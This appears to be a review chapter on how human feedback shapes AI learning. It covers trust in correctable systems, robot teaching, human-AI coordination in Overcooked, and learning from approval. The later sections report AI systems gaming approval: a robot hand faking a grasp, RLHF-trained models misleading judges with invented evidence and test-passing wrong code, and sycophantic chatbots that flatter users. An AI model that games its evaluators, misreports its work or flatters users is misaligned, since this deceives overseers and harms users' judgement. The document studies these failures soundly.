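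The two groups did different work and also differed in whether they thought the program was learning. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these factors with a new version of the face experiment, in which accuracy was fixed at 80%. They then ran two experiments in which a program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and displayed the five words that had influenced it most. The people who gave the most feedback in these experiments corrected the program's answer and also chose better words. The last two columns of the table compare them with people who gave less feedback or none.

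| Experiment | People | How the program seemed to change | Estimated accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Roughly as it did | Lower | Lower |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | Got worse | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Text, online workers | 144 | Improved | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Text, students | 94 | Improved | No significant difference | No significant difference |

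According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, correcting objective errors lowered trust, but the new face experiment did not show this. The only significant effect of correcting the boxes was that people had a less favorable view of how the program had changed. The result for estimated accuracy was borderline (p = 0.05). Two of the experiment's four conditions reused data from 2020, so it isn't an independent test. Whether people believed that the program was learning made no detectable difference. The evidence that giving feedback lowers trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

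Honeycutt and colleagues think the text experiments came out differently because the feedback was partly a matter of opinion. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, but not about whether a box contains a face. Choosing the words may feel like sharing one's reasoning, while redrawing a box feels like correcting a machine's mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but only the text program included explanations of its answers, which could have caused the difference instead.

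In the text experiments, people in every group thought the program was improving even though its accuracy stayed at 80%. A teacher with the same impression might stop teaching too early.

Honeycutt and colleagues recommend that designers explain what the system is doing and let feedback shape its behaviour, instead of using people only to fix obvious mistakes. They also note that all the feedback in their experiments was compulsory. People who can choose when to correct a system may resent it less.

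### Control and the feeling of control

In experiments that Honeycutt and colleagues review, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output even slightly. In another study, users of a program that recommended academic citations rated the same recommendations as more relevant when they could adjust the program's settings.

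But people can feel in control when they are not. In the 2026 face experiment, people who believed the program was learning from them gave an average answer of 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly, although it used none. In the 2020 experiment, people who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the program used their feedback correctly than those who saw it stay the same, so they seem to have taken credit for a scripted improvement. People teaching agents that do learn could easily make this mistake, because many such agents also improve through their own practice.

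According to the same review, people who notice that their feedback changes nothing may end up more frustrated than if the system had offered no controls.

Interventions give the teacher more dependable control than praise or demonstrations do. When a teacher takes over a robot arm, the arm goes where the teacher steers it, whether or not the robot learns anything. Praise and demonstrations take effect later, and their effect is harder to see. A designer could help by showing the teacher how the agent handles the same situation before and after an update.

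### What teachers think the robot has learned

Teachers adapt to what they think a learner has learned, which may not match what it has actually learned. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* proposes a scale for measuring this gap. From lowest to highest, the scale covers robots that never update during or after a lesson, robots that update once when all the teaching is over, robots that update after each attempt, and robots that update continuously. The last is closest to what people expect from a human pupil. A researcher places each robot on the scale twice, once by when it updates and once by when the teacher first sees signs of an update.

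The review applied this scale to 20 studies and found that teachers relied mainly on behaviour such as gaze to judge whether a robot was learning. Some robots followed a script and learned nothing, but they looked in the right places and seemed responsive. Their teachers exaggerated their own movements and adjusted their timing to help, although these robots could not adapt in return or improve from the extra effort.

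The same kind of cue can be useful when the robot does learn. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, one group taught a robot that moved to a new position between demonstrations, and a comparison group taught one that stayed still. Both robots trained only after the last demonstration, so the movement was not a sign of learning. Even so, people who taught the moving robot thought varied examples were more important and gave more varied ones, and their robot performed better.

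When a robot updates between attempts, it and its teacher can adapt to each other. The review describes teachers who simplified their demonstrations as the robot succeeded, and beginners who discovered how a task was structured while teaching it. In another study, a robot first learned from demonstrations and then asked its teacher to compare possible behaviours. It performed better than with demonstrations alone, and users were more satisfied.

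When every update is visible, the teacher has more to follow and often more questions to answer. One system combined quick adjustments during the task with slower retraining in the background, and its teachers experienced the two as a single process. This gave them less to think about, but it also made it harder for them to tell what the robot was doing.

These findings are preliminary. The 20 studies came from the reference list of one earlier survey and used different robots, tasks and measures, so differences between the studies may have little to do with the timing of updates. The review also cites RLIF as a method in which the teacher's control has no lasting effect, even though RLIF's learner trains on every takeover. None of the 20 robots relied on continuous updates alone, so the review can't show whether robots that learn the way people expect would be easier to teach.

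### Cooking together in Overcooked

An agent benefits from a person's mistakes when they compete, but when they share a reward, a mistake by either one lowers it for both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games in which the agent expects the person to play perfectly. In the competitive game, the agent makes a move worth 3 and receives 7 if the person slips up. In the cooperative game, it makes a move that should earn 8 and receives 1 if the person slips up. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself, a method called self-play, has never had to allow for a partner who makes such mistakes.

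Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish, and both receive 20 points. The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used behavioural cloning on half the recordings to build a model of human play, then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this model as its partner. A second model, built from the other half, stood in for a person in simulated tests.

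Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the simulated person, with whom the agent trained with the human model did much better. In a test with 60 real people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent, the agent trained with the human model also scored significantly higher overall, but by a smaller margin. In two kitchens, it roughly matched the best of the others. In some kitchens, a person and this agent outscored two people.

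In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents moved as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to follow the person's choice of route when it was carrying onions, but it took the shorter route regardless of the person's choice when it was fetching soup.

People also adapted to the agents. In another kitchen, a self-play agent always left the pot by the same path, even if someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the gap narrowed with real people. A good joint score can therefore hide a partnership in which only the person adapts. Their own agent could not learn to take advantage of people's flexibility, because it trained with a human model whose behaviour was fixed.

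#### Does the agent need human data?

Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the human model helped simply by exposing the agent to a wider range of situations. But Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that variety alone can achieve a great deal. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, saving a copy of each when it was untrained, half-trained and fully trained, and then trained a new agent to cook with all 96 copies. The random starts produced partners with different habits, and the early copies stood in for beginners.

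In a study with 114 people, this agent served more soup with its human partners than an agent trained with a human model, and people preferred it. However, the comparison put human data at a disadvantage, because the human model had learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen. When Strouse and colleagues left the partly trained copies out of the agent's training, deliveries with a simulated person fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

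Practice with many partners also doesn't tell an agent what a particular person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The agent had learned from the points how to make soup, but it had not learned to notice that its partner was making a different kind.

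*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) added a harder kitchen with both onion and tomato soup and tested agents with 80 people. Among the earlier methods, training with a human model now worked best there. The study's own method, which did better still, trained a program on simulated games to generate partners with different styles and skills, then used a small number of human games to adjust the program towards partners that behave more like people. In two kitchens, agents trained with these partners beat the best earlier method by 60% and 43%. Human data thus seem most useful for choosing which kinds of variety in partners matter.

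Two studies returned to training without human play. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) used a range of deliberately imperfect partners and reports that its agents coordinated well with 40 people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which requires some ability to anticipate the partner's next action.

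Seventy-three people played with this agent in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored higher than five other agents, four of which had trained in those kitchens. People also found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The result supports a suggestion Carroll and colleagues made seven years earlier, that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. But none of the five rivals had trained on human play, so the study doesn't show how much human data would have helped.

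### Familiar partners and copied mistakes

People can prefer working with agents trained on human habits even when the team achieves no more. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people clearly preferred the agent trained with a human model to one trained in a population of other agents, though they served about as much soup with either. In the 2024 study, people liked consistent partners and complained about agents that moved onions around for no apparent reason.

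One way to try to make an agent's behaviour familiar and predictable is to train it to imitate people directly. In simulated tests by Carroll and colleagues, imitators cooked better with the simulated person than self-play agents did, but they also got stuck, for instance by walking into each other over and over. The researchers had to add a rule that made an imitator take a random action after three steps in the same place. The agents trained with the human model generally did better than the imitators.

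Imitators also copy people's mistakes, as the robots trained on roundabout demonstrations did. Language models similarly repeat people's false beliefs. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked models 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful because they had learned to predict human writing more accurately, including its popular errors.

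Familiarity can make the flaws an agent learns from people harder to notice. Suppose the nurses on a ward respond faster to some patients than to others for no medical reason. A robot trained on their rounds will learn the same order of priority, and the nurses will find its behaviour natural. They will find the robot easier to work with because it is predictable, but the same patients will still wait longer.

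One remedy is to imitate people only to create a practice partner and then train the agent on the task reward, as Carroll and colleagues did. The agent could then learn to work around human mistakes without making them itself. This works only if the task reward captures what people want, and the tomato soup example shows that it may not. Otherwise, someone has to correct the flaws in the demonstrations before training, which is possible only for flaws that somebody recognises.

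### When approval becomes the target

A learner trained on people's judgements earns reward for whatever looks good to them. The standard example, which OpenAI described in a 2017 blog post, comes from experiments by Christiano and colleagues on learning from comparisons. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing the clips could not judge depth, and they approved. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

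Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in text and code. One language model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained the first to score well on a reward model of human judgements and the second to pass the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people made. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

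Training made people 6 to 14 percentage points more likely to approve of the output, depending on the set-up, but hardly improved its correctness. The table shows the share of judgements that were wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

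In the first row, people did worse than a coin toss. They accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The trained model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model learned to write hard-to-read code that passed people's own tests despite being wrong.

#### A dispute about the experiment

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts. They found that the program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could not tell whether an answer was right. The language model therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound convincing.

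Fluri and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three set-ups with a newer model, room to reason before answering, and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they looked only briefly at the programming task, where the program had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

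*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team argues that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real judges, who don't have time to check a long text. They stand by their claim that the model learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

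The reply makes a fair point about judges who lack time, but it does not explain why the language model also had to work without most of the story. The original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented its training as standard. The results are best read as showing what happens when neither the learner nor its judge can check the facts, and they give little idea of how often ordinary training has this effect. As with the white lines around the robot hand, the repair is to let the judge see more.

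#### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

ChatGPT provides stronger evidence that approval can mislead a developer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

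OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Afterwards it promised to add such tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good.

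This feedback differed from that in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, whose judges earned more for being right. A thumbs-up means that a user liked an answer, and users aren't paid to check it. Fluri and colleagues doubt that experiment but accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading systems in practice.

### Flattery and dependence

Users' ratings would be less of a problem if people could tell when flattery was harming them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, in which people received either flattering or more balanced responses about a conflict with another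 person. In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives.

People who received the flattering responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Their increased trust was unrelated to the model's competence. A developer who trained a model on their ratings would have rewarded the flattery that made them less likely to apologise.

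Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, with 3,285 people who discussed political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with one that challenged them did the opposite. People still preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it less biased. A more honest system may therefore lose users to a more flattering one, which gives developers a commercial reason to tolerate some sycophancy.

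These experiments measured people's reactions soon after brief conversations. When people say they would use a chatbot again, that doesn't show that they depend on it. Only studies lasting months could show whether people stop consulting friends or forming their own judgements. Even regular use isn't harmful if the advice is good and people can tell when it isn't.

One way to reduce the harm is to ask for ratings later. Someone who has just been told that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault may press thumbs-up at once, but might answer differently a week later, when the two are still not speaking. Late ratings are harder to collect, and other events in the meantime can affect them, so the program would need more of them to learn the same amount. But they would reward advice for how it turned out as well as how it felt to hear.
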